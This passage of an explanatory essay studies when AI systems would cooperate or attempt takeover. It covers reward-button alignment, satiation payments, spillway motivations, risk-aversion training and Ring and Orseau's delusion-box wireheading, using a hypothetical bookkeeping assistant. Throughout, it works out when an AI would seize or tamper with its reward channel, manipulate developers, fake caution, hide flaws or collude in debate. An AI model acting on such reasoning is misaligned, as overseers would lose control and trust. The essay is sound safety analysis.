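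The threshold shows that the risk of a takeover depends on whether the system would try, as well as on whether it could succeed. An assistant that earns 0.9 a day won't try to seize the keypad if it knows it has only a 50% chance of succeeding. In practice this is less reassuring, because $p$ is the system's own estimate. An overconfident assistant might try when its real chance was small, and although it would probably fail, it could do a lot of damage. $C$ is an estimate too, and it falls if the assistant doubts that the operator will keep scoring fairly.

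### Goals that people can cheaply satisfy

The assistant's threshold is high because a typical day at the firm already gives it nine tenths of the maximum its goal allows. A system whose utility is proportional to the resources it controls could have a much lower threshold. If people let it have one unit for cooperating, and a successful takeover would bring it a million, then $C = 1$, $S = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $F = 0$, and its threshold is one in a million. Weakness keeps the assistant cooperating, but it would hardly restrain this system, because almost any chance of success would be worth taking.

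Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) works out what it would cost to deter such a system from attempting a takeover with payment alone. If a paperclip-making system of this kind believed it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe's resources. The system might not believe the offer, and if people did hand over the resources, it would be in a good position to seize the rest.

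Salamon shows how the shape of a goal affects the choice, using systems that want up to $n$ copies of a particular genome. If $n$ copies would fit into a trillionth of the universe, a system guaranteed that trillionth has nothing to gain from the rest, so its threshold is 1. If $n$ copies would fill the whole universe, the system values that trillionth very little and would prefer a 10% chance of getting everything.

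If $n$ is much larger than that, the system's choices may depend mostly on the small chance that strange physics would give it access to far more resources. Salamon's example is a probability of $10^{-20}$ of being able to make $10^{200}$ copies, which outweighs anything the system could achieve by ordinary means. It would then prioritise physics experiments, and controlling twice as much of the universe would not double its chance of a discovery. She suggests that this could make even a very ambitious system fairly cautious. This seems an unreliable basis for expecting caution, since a system that bases its choices on such remote possibilities might also find one that favours immediate conflict.

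A maximum score encourages cooperation only if people can supply most of it, and some sensory goals have no maximum or a very high one. Suppose the assistant's code added up scores for as long as it ran, instead of stopping at day 1,000, but the firm still planned to retire it on that day. Cooperation would be worth 900 points, as before. But if a successful takeover let it run for a million days, it could collect 1,000,000 points, and its threshold would be 0.0009. If the keypad also accepted any whole number, $C$ and $S$ could be infinite or undefined, as in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, in which case there would be no threshold to calculate.

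A goal about the world can also be easy to satisfy. If the assistant wanted only for the firm to pay 100 invoices correctly, a few ordinary weeks might be enough. So a high threshold comes from a limited goal that people can easily satisfy, whether or not it is sensory.

Designers would choose a sensory goal because it is easy to write. Shulman's conference abstract, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, describes a "bootstrap problem" in which early systems have not yet learned the concepts needed to specify what their designers want. But if people securely control the resources that would satisfy a system's preferences, the system has a reason to comply with their requests almost whatever those preferences are. Its designers can then choose a utility function that is simple to engineer. An obvious candidate is a sum of scores over a limited number of days, and the operator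 can give a high score just by typing it.

The argument depends on the word "securely", and Shulman accepts that a sufficiently powerful system could seize the resources. He is most interested in intermediate systems that are uncertain whether they would win a conflict. He argues that, with few exceptions, utility functions make a system risk-averse about resources, so it prefers a moderate amount for certain to a gamble on a much larger one. Such a system would accept a credible offer of cooperation unless it thought it was very likely to win.

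### Byrnes's reward button

AIXI's goal is part of its equation, but a trained system's goals depend on what it learns. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers a future AI that works somewhat like the human brain, and describes how developers might give it a simple goal that they could use to get work from it. They would connect its reward function to a physical button, so that pressing the button gave it reward. Once the AI wanted the button pressed, they could promise to press it in return for an app or a better solar cell.

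Byrnes has in mind a system that makes plans using a learned model of the world and a value function, which is a learned estimate of how good each plan is. Rewards gradually change the value function, and so change the system's goals. Byrnes would first let the system learn about the world in a closed environment, for example from YouTube videos. The developers would then turn off competing motives such as curiosity, or make them much weaker than the button's reward, and they might reset the value function to zero. Next they would press the button a few times while the system watched on video, and give a reward just after each press so that the system would learn to value the press.

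Byrnes compares the button to an addictive drug. People become addicted by taking a drug, not by hearing about it, and the system would likewise have to experience a few presses before it wanted more. He doesn't think it would need many. Someone who has had one delicious meal at a restaurant can plan another visit, including booking a table and finding out which bus to take during roadworks, whereas AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go, needed millions of rewards before it played well. The developers would also need a record of pressing the button whenever they had promised to, so that the system trusted them.

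Byrnes expects the system to want a person to press the button, and probably not to want reward as such. A button press is an event in the world, so this would not strictly be a sensory goal. Byrnes compares it to hunger, since wanting to eat when you are hungry is not the same as wanting reward, even though eating leads to reward. The system would still be in much the same position as the bookkeeping assistant, because people would control something it wanted and would give up almost nothing by providing it.

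In the comments on the post, one reader doubts that the training would produce this goal, because human addicts often wish they didn't want the drug or look for a better one, and a highly intelligent system might end up wanting something only loosely related to the button. Byrnes answers that addicts wish to quit because they have other desires, and the developers would have removed such desires from the system. He also assumes that the system keeps learning after training, so if it came to want other red buttons pressed, it would get no reward from them and would soon lose interest. This answer is reasonable if the developers can stop the system from changing its own code or wiring up a new button, and Byrnes relies on security measures for that.

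In Byrnes's most ambitious example, the system runs a business. The developer gives it \$100,000 and promises to press the button if he can later withdraw \$1 billion from the same bank account. After withdrawing the money, he waits a year before pressing the button, while lawyers and accountants look for law-breaking and "funny business". He alone decides what counts as funny business, so the system has a reason to ask him about doubtful cases in advance. Byrnes admits that a system able to make \$1 billion on its own could probably find a way to steal the button or manipulate the developer, and suggests that readers may prefer to imagine a smaller project, such as a successful app.

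Despite this, he calls reward button alignment "a terrible plan" and thinks people should abandon the whole approach. As systems became more capable, one would eventually be able to seize the button or manipulate people into pressing it, and it would have a motive to stop anyone from interfering. He wrote the post partly because he expects such plans to tempt people anyway, and partly because this one looks less hopeless as a temporary step toward something better.

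Another reader was more positive about training systems to seek reward during an intermediate period. This training might make them less likely to scheme for long-term aims. Developers could also try to make them care only about the current training episode, which could reduce the risk of their seizing control of the reward process. This reader and Byrnes may not disagree much, since both are discussing a temporary measure. They differ more on whether developers could use that period to make the next one safer.

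### Work that the operator can check

How well the assistant works depends on how well the operator can check the results. Suppose an accurate ledger passes her checks 95% of the time and a careless one 10%. She types a score of 0.9 when a ledger passes and 0.2 when it doesn't. The expected score is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865 for the accurate ledger and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 for the careless one, so the assistant will keep an accurate ledger.

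Now suppose the operator asks for a plan to protect the firm from fraud for the next 20 years. She can't test such a plan, so she scores it on whether it convinces her. A sound plan is complicated and has a 60% chance of convincing her, while a simpler plan with a hidden flaw has an 80% chance. With the same scores as before, the sound plan has an expected score of 0.62 and the flawed one 0.76, so the assistant will write the flawed plan. If the operator promises a higher score for a convincing plan, the flawed plan's advantage grows.

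A high takeover threshold doesn't protect against this, because the assistant hasn't touched the keypad and risks little more than a low score if the operator notices the flaw. To the assistant, writing the flawed plan is a way of cooperating. Byrnes quotes a related point from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that rewarding an AI system for results assumes we can tell whether those results are in our interest.

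Byrnes's year of waiting makes more work checkable. He argues that the developer in his example needs no special skill at overseeing AI, because lawyers and accountants can do the checking, and a year gives the police or angry members of the public time to discover anything these professionals miss. These checks can easily confirm that the money is in the bank, but they are less reliable for the methods the system used, because some harms stay hidden for more than a year or never come to light.

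Waiting longer before scoring would catch more problems, but a system with a limited goal can't wait indefinitely for its score. The bookkeeping assistant adds up scores over only 1,000 days, so a score that arrived at the end of the 20-year plan wouldn't count toward its goal. If its designers extended the goal to cover 20 years, it could gain more by controlling the keypad for all that time. Its takeover threshold would then fall unless the firm also kept it in high-scoring work for 20 years.

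One hope is that a reward button would only have to work for a short time. Developers would ask the system for a better way to align AI with human intentions and press the button if they liked the answer. Byrnes thinks this could fail in two ways. First, the system might produce a plan that convinces the developers but doesn't work. This is a serious danger because the work that would help most with AI safety is often hard to check, and leading researchers disagree about what a good plan looks like. Second, the system might find it easier to seize the button or manipulate the developers than to solve the problem, and Byrnes expects that it would.

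Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* explains the difficulty with an analogy to dogs. A hungry dog may be more willing to do what its trainer asks, because it wants the food she offers. But if the trainer can't see the dog, or someone has spilled food nearby, hunger makes the dog less willing. Redwood Research thinks safety work that people can't verify is more like the second situation, because an AI may be able to get what it wants without doing the work properly.

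Byrnes doubts that hiding the button would lead the system to value the work itself instead of the button. The developers could pause the system after it sent an email, score the email and then deliver the reward directly, so that the reward seemed to the system to come from sending a good email. But the reward would still depend on what the developers noticed, so he expects the system to learn to value seeming to complete its tasks, and to learn that getting caught, rather than misbehaving, is bad.

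Debate is another way to extend what people can check. The developers could ask one copy of the system for an alignment plan and another copy to explain what is wrong with it, then press the reward button for whichever copy was more convincing. A developer might recognise a flaw they could never have found alone, because understanding a flaw is often easier than finding it. Byrnes finds debate more interesting in this setting than he used to, but he points out that both copies, and any AI system acting as judge, would gain from controlling the reward buttons. He expects them to cooperate to get that control.

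## How long does the cooperation last, and can it be extended by payment?

The assistant keeps honest accounts only while they are its best route to points, and that can change without any change in what it wants. Suppose that at first it has a 10% chance of seizing the keypad and keeping control of it. An attempt is worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 points, against 900 for honest work at 0.9 a day. Over the next few months the assistant learns the office routine, takes charge of the firm's passwords, and handles so much of the business that nobody could easily switch it off. Its chance of success is now 0.95. An attempt is worth 95% of the points still available and honest work only 90%, so the assistant goes for the keypad. (The number of days left makes no difference here, because it shrinks both totals in the same proportion.)

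Cooperation can also end while the assistant is still weak. Suppose it learns at the start that the firm will replace it after 100 days. Honest work is then worth only 90 points, while a successful attempt could still bring 1,000 if it also prevented the replacement. The threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.09, so a 10% chance of success is enough. Higher scores wouldn't solve this, because a perfect score every evening would bring only 100 points in 100 days, the same as the expected total from an attempt with a 10% chance of success. The firm could, however, keep the retired assistant running on a cheap computer and type 1 for it every evening for the other 900 days. Its expected total from honest work would then be 990, and its threshold would be 0.99, higher than the 0.9 it would have had with no planned replacement.

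### What good behaviour shows

The assistant's ledgers look the same as its chance of taking the keypad climbs from 0.1 to 0.89. Suppose the firm initially thinks the assistant is equally likely to want correct books or points. Either kind of assistant would keep accurate ledgers while it was weak, so after 500 accurate ledgers the firm should still think the two equally likely. The ledgers show that the assistant is competent, but not what it would do with a 95% chance of taking the keypad.

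Much of machine ethics, the field that studies how to make artificial agents behave ethically, assumed that people would stay more powerful than the agents and could use incentives to get them to cooperate. *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) argues that an advanced agent could plausibly impose its preferences by force, so it would have to want the same outcomes as humanity for their own sake. The paper also questions how much designers can learn from testing, because an agent's knowledge, abilities and incentives change as it becomes more sophisticated, and a motive that used to produce harmless behaviour could later cause a catastrophe.

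*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book, calls the sudden change a treacherous turn. In Bostrom's story, driverless vehicles and military robots have fewer accidents as they get smarter, and people conclude that smarter systems are safer. Researchers then test a more general system in a closed environment. It behaves better as they make it smarter, so they let it out. The trend was real, but it held only while the system was too weak to achieve its goals better by other means.

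A system may plan such a turn, behaving well so that people let it grow stronger, or it may turn without a plan because it discovers a better way to achieve its goal. Bostrom gives an example of the second kind, a system whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers and earns money until it is intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. The bookkeeping assistant doesn't need a plan either, because it can compare its options every morning and stop cooperating when another option serves its goal better.

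Bostrom also imagines a system that accepts shutdown, and even malfunctions in a reassuring way, so that its programmers will trust a successor that has a similar goal. The assistant would have no reason to do this, because only the scores it receives itself count toward its total.

The firm would learn more from a test in which the assistant believed it could win. The firm could leave the keypad unguarded for an evening, but a capable assistant might suspect a trap. Forethought considers such suspicion helpful to people because it makes a system less confident of success. If the assistant thinks there is a 30% chance that an apparent opportunity is a test, it can't give an attempt more than a 70% chance of working.

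### Giving the system nearly everything it wants

When the assistant's chance of success reaches 0.95, the firm can still respond with higher scores. Let $s$ be the share of the greatest possible utility that people offer for cooperating, and $q$ the system's probability that they will keep their word. If a failed attempt and a broken promise are both worth nothing, the system does better by cooperating as long as

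$$p < s\,q$$

An assistant that gets 0.99 a day and trusts the operator completely will cooperate when $p$ is 0.95. If it is only 95% sure that she will keep paying, $sq$ is about 0.94, which is less than $p$, and it will try to take the keypad.

Redwood Research proposes this kind of payment, which it calls satiation. Developers would satisfy a preference they never intended the AI system to have if doing so takes few resources, as long as they don't catch the system behaving dangerously.

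Redwood Research thinks the most likely preference of this kind is a desire for reward or high scores. Developers can easily have a grader give a high score. Some systems might want the reward to change their weights, the numbers that determine a trained model's behaviour. Developers could satisfy these systems by computing that change, and would not have to use the resulting model. It would be much harder to satisfy a system that wanted influence over the models doing the company's most important work, or one that wanted reward as a means to long-term power.

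To show how this could prevent a takeover, Redwood Research retells a story by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra about a system called Alex. Alex wants reward and sometimes hides flaws in its work to get it. Its developers catch some of this and give it negative reward, which teaches Alex to hide things better. After several rounds they no longer see any misbehaviour, and eventually Alex takes control. In Redwood's version, the developers discover that Alex wouldn't trade a certain reward of 1 for anything that carried more than a 1% chance of 0. They give it a reward of 1 after every task unless they catch it undermining them, plus a small bonus for good work. Undermining them would now mean risking a lot of reward for very little gain.

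A satisfied system would also be harder for outsiders to recruit and would have less reason to hide what it wanted. Redwood Research adds that keeping such bargains could help later systems trust people, and that people may have a moral obligation to the system anyway.

To find an adequate payment, developers would give the system a real task and let it choose between a guaranteed payment, perhaps with a bonus for good work, and a 99% chance of whatever it wants most that the developers can easily provide. If it gambles and loses, it gets a neutral outcome, such as an average reward. The developers adjust the guaranteed payment until the system is roughly indifferent. They repeat this for many kinds of task, since a system might want different things when chatting and when writing code, and then pay these amounts in ordinary use. If the best score the bookkeeping assistant can get is 1 and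 the neutral outcome is 0, the method gives a payment of 0.99 a day and leaves 0.01 for a bonus.

The lottery may not predict how a system would treat a real opportunity to take over. The lottery's odds are stated, but a system planning a takeover has to estimate its own chance of failing, and Redwood Research thinks overconfidence may be common in current systems. The method also assumes that the system's preferences start afresh with each task. If a system wanted its weights stored permanently, experimenters couldn't honestly offer this anew in each experiment, because they would either store the weights or not.

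It may also be hard to find out what a system wants. In an informal trial, Redwood Research offered Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a \$50 donation to a charity it picked, with \$5 more for good work, and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model chose the donation in one of two conversations and rejected both options in the other. Both times it denied having hidden preferences of this kind. Two conversations are very little evidence, and a system that did want reward might deny it if it expected people to disapprove.

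Redwood Research recommends satiation only where it doesn't make a system more ambitious or much less useful, and would prefer that developers prevent unwanted motives in the first place. It mainly has in mind a system that largely wants to help and can't yet disempower anyone, but whose desire for high scores makes its safety research sloppy.

### Would a satisfied system still work?

With 0.99 guaranteed, the assistant can gain only 0.01 a day by working well. That is enough for a perfect maximiser like AIXI. If the chances of passing the operator's checks are the same as before, the accurate ledger has an expected score of 0.9995 and the careless one 0.991. AIXI would choose the accurate ledger as reliably as if the gap were a hundred times larger.

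Trained systems may not behave like this. A system may keep trying after its code has failed the tests ten times because it wants reward, and it might give up sooner if most of the reward were guaranteed. Commenters on drafts of Redwood Research's proposal disagreed about this more than about anything else. Some could hardly imagine why guaranteeing reward would make a system less useful, while others thought it almost certainly would. Further training might restore the effort, but it could also cause "hedonic adaptation", so that no reward that developers could easily provide would satisfy the system any longer.

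Redwood Research argues that a large loss of effort would at least be evidence that the system was less dangerous to begin with. A system that doesn't pursue the last 0.01 of reward is probably not pursuing reward single-mindedly enough to organise a takeover.

Forethought considers the same worry about paying AI systems with money. Even if each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, a system won't necessarily work less hard for it, because differences in utility only describe which gambles the system prefers. Rich people often work less for an extra dollar because they also prefer to avoid effort, and Forethought thinks developers can probably avoid giving AI systems that preference.

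A small bonus may even be an advantage on work that the operator can't check. The flawed 20-year plan against fraud was worth 0.14 more to the assistant than the sound one, because it was more likely to convince her. With 0.99 guaranteed and a bonus of 0.01 for a convincing plan, the flawed plan is worth only 0.002 more, so even a weak wish to protect the firm could lead the assistant to choose the sound one. Redwood Research hopes for something similar in safety research, and suggests dropping the bonus altogether for such work. But this works only if the assistant has some better motive. An assistant that only adds up scores has none, so without a bonus it would be indifferent between the two plans.

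### A motive that developers train in

A trained system's desire for reward may be a jumble of habits that no single payment satisfies. In *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, another post on Redwood Research's blog, Anders suggests that developers deliberately train systems to have a motive that is easier to satisfy.

The proposal addresses reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its trainers didn't intend. For example, a model might pass the tests on its code by copying the expected answers into the program. Training then strengthens whatever motive produced the trick, which could be a dangerous one, such as a desire for power. Anders would first give the model a fairly harmless motive that could also lead to the trick, the desire to score well on the current task. The proposal's name comes from the channel that carries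 excess water safely past a dam.

The maximum score should fully satisfy the model's desire for a high score, and the model should believe its developers when they describe how they will score its work. During training, the score is the reward. In ordinary use, the developers promise the maximum score for any faithful attempt at the task and let the model inspect the scoring function. The desire for a high score should then stop affecting the model's choices, leaving its other motives to guide them.

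This is not strictly a sensory goal, because the score is whatever the developers' rule would assign to the work, and no particular memory cell has to contain it. A model with this motive would gain nothing by overwriting a stored number. Anders compares it to a student who takes pride in work that deserved a good grade, even when the teacher has recorded a lower one by mistake.

Early experiments give the idea some support. *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* describes training Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B on documents about a fictional AI system with the spillway motive. The researchers next trained it on 200 programming problems with answers in which the system had no guaranteed score and decided to cheat. They then rewarded it for passing tests on problems where one test was wrong, so correct code would fail. On ten new problems, with a prompt that promised the maximum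 score, the model cheated about 10% of the time. Without the training on the 200 answers, it cheated about 100% of the time.

They also tried giving models explicit permission to cheat during training, a method called inoculation prompting. Models given general permission later cheated on about half of the new problems, while those given permission only for the exact trick cheated on almost none. These models had no preparatory training, so it isn't fair to compare them with models that did.

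In the comments on *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"*, readers suggested that the model might have learned to cheat only when the prompt contained certain words. They proposed changing a few words of the training prompt to see whether the cheating stopped. The paper reports that, without a guaranteed score, the model cheated even on simple problems where honest code would have passed. A model that wanted a high score but was otherwise well behaved would have had no reason to do that, so training had not fully instilled the intended motive.

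Anders also expects drawbacks. The new motive might displace better ones during training, and once a high score was guaranteed, the model might find it harder to use skills it had learned while pursuing one. A model with a single goal could also be better at scheming than a model with a collection of bad habits. Promising a high score also wouldn't stop cheating that had become habitual.

### Making large gains less attractive

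A system that wants scores may also want something that takes resources, such as paperclips, so Forethought would pay AI systems in money or computing time instead of points. But the paperclip-making system that would accept only more than half the universe would demand an even larger share if it doubted that people would pay. If it had a 50% chance of taking over and thought there was only a 51% chance that people would pay, the share it required would rise to 0.5/0.51, or about 98%.

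Forethought would therefore train systems to be risk-averse, so that each additional dollar matters less to them than the one before. Its example is a system whose utility from $w$ dollars is $u(w)=1-e^{-0.01w}$, which rises quickly at first and never exceeds 1. With the same probabilities as before, a payment of $x$ dollars is enough if

$$0.51\,(1-e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5$$

This requires $x$ to be greater than $100\ln 51$, or a little over 393. Forethought puts the price at about \$394, which is equivalent to roughly 10 cents a day at an interest rate of 10% a year. The payment still has to provide 98% of the greatest possible utility, but \$394 is now enough to provide it, rather than 98% of the universe.

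A system can also be too risk-averse. If its utility from money levelled off even faster, it might prefer a 99% chance of stealing \$10 to a 51% chance of earning \$394. But Forethought thinks there is a wide range between too little risk aversion and too much. A system whose utility levelled off 10,000 times more slowly would cost about \$1,000 a day, which might be an affordable wage for a very capable worker.

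Almost any goal is easier to achieve with money, so Forethought conjectures that training a system to be cautious about resources would also make it cautious about whatever it ultimately wants. A system that valued paperclips in proportion to their number, and knew what money could buy, would have to change its goal to behave as trained, unless it faked caution during training. Forethought accepts that the training would then fail.

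Developers can afford to train systems only on small gambles, and Forethought is not confident that the caution systems learn this way would carry over to a real chance of taking over the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this with hypothetical choices. According to *Can risk aversion learned at low stakes generalize*, a post about the work, even the best models chose the risky option, labelled "Rebel", about a third of the time when the stakes were astronomical. The post calls the results "encouraging but insufficient".

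In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as though they always had the description in front of them. The models became more cautious, but the two from Google's Gemma family took on the character much more readily than the two from Alibaba's Qwen family. The training also strengthened all four models' preference for short-term reward.

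The leading models already show some caution. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash valued gambles at about 5% below their average payout when the stakes were low, and about 15% below when the stakes reached \$10 million. Forethought's example is far more extreme, because a system with that utility function would prefer a certain \$70 to an even chance of \$10 million.

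### One preference that payment can't satisfy

A system with many preferences may always have a use for more resources. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to a person who needs oxygen and also wants to improve the world. Even with enough air, the person still has a reason to seek more wealth and influence. Likewise, one insatiable preference makes a system's whole set of preferences insatiable. Even a system that only wanted to paint one car red could spend unlimited resources on becoming more certain that the car was red and on stopping anyone from ever painting it blue.

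This objection is about a superintelligence that can already do as it likes. A system that might still fail can do better by cooperating, even if one of its preferences is unsatisfied. Suppose that nine tenths of a system's possible utility comes from scores, and one tenth from an ambitious aim that people won't support. If people give the system perfect scores, it gets 0.9 out of a possible 1, so its threshold is 0.9. If they give it half the possible score, its threshold is 0.45. Raising the scores from half to perfect therefore doubles the threshold, even though the system is never fully satisfied. This result depends on the ambitious aim having a limited weight. If the aim's value grew without limit, in proportion to the resources the system controlled, the scores would hardly matter.

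Redwood Research uses the same proportions to illustrate another danger. Once the system is sure of its scores, they no longer give it a reason to prefer one undetected action to another, so the ambitious tenth determines what it does when it doesn't expect to be caught. For example, it might deliberately do poor safety research. Redwood Research accepts that developers would sometimes do better to leave the desire for scores unsatisfied. Before satisfying it, developers would want evidence that nearly all the system's unintended preferences were easy to satisfy, which is harder to get than evidence that some are.

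### Promises that a system may not believe

Payment also fails if the system doesn't expect to receive it. Developers control almost everything that a system sees, so it has reason to doubt even the record of what they paid in the past. It may mistake a real offer for an experiment, since researchers often test AI systems with invented offers. Redwood Research adds that a system may be especially doubtful when developers are about to stop needing its trust. The bookkeeping assistant could have this problem after 500 evenings of high scores, because that history fits both a program in which the scores continue and one in which they stop when the firm buys new software.

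Forethought's main remedy is for people to pay what they promise, during training as well as in ordinary use. Small payments help because a system can see that people lose little by making them, and developers can build a long record of paying. They could also reserve a communication channel in which nobody makes false offers, or set up a charitable trust with a legal duty to grant reasonable requests from AI systems. Some writers would go further and give the systems rights to own property and make contracts. A rival who tried to bribe a system would usually have no such record, and the system would have to consider that the bribe might be a test.

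None of this can make $q$ equal to 1. If the assistant gets a perfect score every evening and is 98% sure this will continue, it will still try to seize the keypad once its chance of success passes 98%. Forethought and Redwood Research both accept that payment may not restrain AI systems powerful enough to be almost certain of winning. They hope that, before such systems exist, people can get safety research from weaker ones and use it to build later systems that cooperate without payment.

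## Why does a sensory goal lead to wireheading?

Once the assistant is nearly certain it would succeed, simple arithmetic decides whether it should take over its reward channel. Suppose it can get a small device fitted to the keypad's cable. Arranging this takes a whole day, so it files no report and scores 0 that evening. From the next evening on, the device sends a 1 to the memory cell, whatever the operator types. With $n$ days left, tampering brings $n-1$ points and honest work at 0.9 a day brings $0.9n$, so tampering is better when

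$$n-1>0.9\,n,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n>10$$

At the start of its 1,000 days, the assistant would get 999 points by tampering and 900 by keeping the books honestly. With ten days left, either option would earn 9 points, and with fewer than ten, honest work would earn more.

The calculation assumes that tampering is possible, works, and goes unpunished. If the firm found the device after a week and switched the assistant off, tampering would bring only 6 points. If tampering takes $c$ days and honest work earns $s$ points a day, tampering earns more than honest work only when $n$ is greater than $c/(1-s)$. If honest work earned 0.99 a day, the assistant would need more than 100 days left to gain by tampering, and at a perfect 1 it would never gain.

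An assistant with a world-model goal, such as the number of invoices the firm has paid correctly, would instead choose to work honestly. If it handles 20 invoices a day, spending a day on the cable means 20 fewer get paid, and the device never pays any. It would finish with 19,980 paid invoices if it tampered, compared with 20,000 without tampering.

The reward-sum assistant could come to expect that tampering works without ever having touched the cable. Suppose two programs still fit its history. In the first, which is 100 bits long, the score is always the operator's opinion of the report. In the second, which is 104 bits long, the score is whatever number is in the memory cell, normally the one she typed. Both programs have made the same prediction every evening, so AIXI's rule weighs them only by length and gives the second a probability of 1/17, or about 6%. If the attempt fails and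 nobody minds, the assistant loses one day and goes back to earning 0.9, for a total of 899.1, compared with 999 if it succeeds. The expected total from trying is 1/17 × 999 + 16/17 × 899.1, or about 905 points, which is more than the 900 it would earn without tampering. Any probability above about 0.9% would justify the attempt.

The assistant may not even need an experiment to rule out the first program. It can do so if a technician tests the keypad by typing 0.5 while the operator is on holiday, and 0.5 arrives as the day's score. *Delusion Box*, an article on the LessWrong mirror GreaterWrong, credits Yudkowsky with an early version of the general argument. He held that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

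### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau generalized the argument to other sensory goals. They divide the environment into two parts, an inner environment and a delusion box. The inner environment is the world as it would normally appear to the agent, which for the assistant means the office and everyone in it. All of its output passes through the delusion box before reaching the agent.

At each step $t$, the agent's action has two parts. One is an ordinary action, which goes to the inner environment. The other is a program $d_t$, which the box runs. If the inner environment outputs $o^e_t$, the agent receives

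$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$$

The box is a function from observations to observations, and the agent writes the function. Each observation here includes the reward. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. The assistant might program it to replace the score with 1 and leave the documents and the camera picture alone.

AIXI's formula doesn't need to change, because the inner environment and the box together are another environment that a program can describe. The agent doesn't know in advance that part of its action controls a box, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to consider this sufficiently probable. They also assume that the inner environment can't read the box's program and, at this stage, that nothing can destroy the agent or change its code. The agent therefore has nothing to lose by using the box, much as the assistant has nothing to lose if nobody punishes tampering.

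### What four agents do with it

Ring and Orseau give the box to four agents that plan the same way but have different goals. The reinforcement-learning agent, whose utility is its reward, programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

They also work out how confident it has to be. Let $P$ be the probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward the agent expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$, even if the agent gets nothing when there is no box. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if the agent gets perfect rewards when there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

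$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The limit is about 0.91 for an average reward of 0.9, and 0.625 for an average of 0.4. These limits are high because the calculation makes every doubtful assumption in favour of honesty. The assistant needed a probability of only about 0.9% because it could go back to work after a failed attempt.

The goal-seeking agent's target loses half its value with each step of delay, so the agent programs the box to show it the shortest sequence of observations that would count as success. If this sequence takes $k$ steps and reaching the target honestly takes $l$ steps, the agent is sure to use the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{k-l}$. Suppose the assistant's target was a message on its screen approving the annual accounts, which it could fake in one day or earn in ten. Any probability above 1/512 would be enough, because honest work would take nine more days and halve the target's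 value nine more times.

The prediction-seeking agent can use the box to make its inputs trivially predictable. Ring and Orseau argue from the number of mistakes the agent makes while learning. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half the total weight of the programs that still fit, so if the true environment has a weight of $2^{-100}$, the agent makes roughly 100 errors before learning it. The environments that contain a box have a larger combined weight. If that weight is $2^{-20}$, the agent needs only about 20 errors to become convinced that it has a box. It can then use the box to show itself only zeros, which it predicts without error.

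The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception, because it tries to rule out as many programs as possible. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, evaluated a fixed number of steps ahead, where $\rho(h)$ is the combined weight of the programs that still fit the history $h$. Invented observations don't help it. The agent wrote the box's program, so every hypothesis that includes a box predicts what the box will show, and seeing the output rules none of them out. To narrow them down, the agent has to observe the inner environment. According to Ring and Orseau, it will not consistently use the box.

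Self-deception harms the other three agents to different degrees. The reinforcement-learning agent needs to falsify only the reward, so it can still see the office, read messages and reason about them. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them to the world. Ring and Orseau think this makes those two agents more like human drug users than the reinforcement-learning agent is.

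A sensory goal leads to wireheading when false inputs can raise the quantity that the agent maximises. This is not true of every sensory goal. The knowledge-seeking agent's goal is also a function of its interaction history, but it does not lead to wireheading. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it behaves as its designers intended. That is little evidence that it would be useful. A knowledge-seeking bookkeeper, for example, would want to find out everything about the firm's accounts, and might learn a great deal by introducing an error and observing the result.

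Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems with proofs. The first two arguments are close to proofs, because the inequalities follow from the definitions once the agent gives the box enough probability, but Ring and Orseau assume that exploration will raise the probability that far. The argument about the prediction-seeking agent combines an approximate bound on errors with an informal account of what the agent does next. The result for the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows the true environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. Later writers have sometimes dropped these qualifications. For example, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which builds on AIXI, cites Ring and Orseau's paper for the claim that AIXI eventually degenerates into "reward hijacking".

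### Changing the goal and changing the input

An assistant with a device on its cable still has the same goal, because it runs the same `value` function, which adds up `day.score`. It could instead edit the function so that every day counts as 1, whatever the score, and then it would need no device. An agent can have good reason to use one of these methods and refuse the other, even though they seem to produce the same result.

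*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can rewrite their own goals or decision rules at any time. It compares three ways such an agent might evaluate its future. A hedonistic agent rates each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function, but assumes that changing its own code won't change how it chooses actions. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts how it would behave after modifying itself.

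Suppose that, after the edit, the assistant would see no point in working and would stop filing reports, so the operator would type 0 every evening. The three kinds of agent would evaluate the edit like this:

| Kind of agent | Function it uses to rate the future | What it expects to do after the edit | Value of editing | Value of not editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The edited one | Makes no difference to the rating | 1,000 | 900 |
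| Ignorant | The present one | Go on filing good reports | 900 | 900 |
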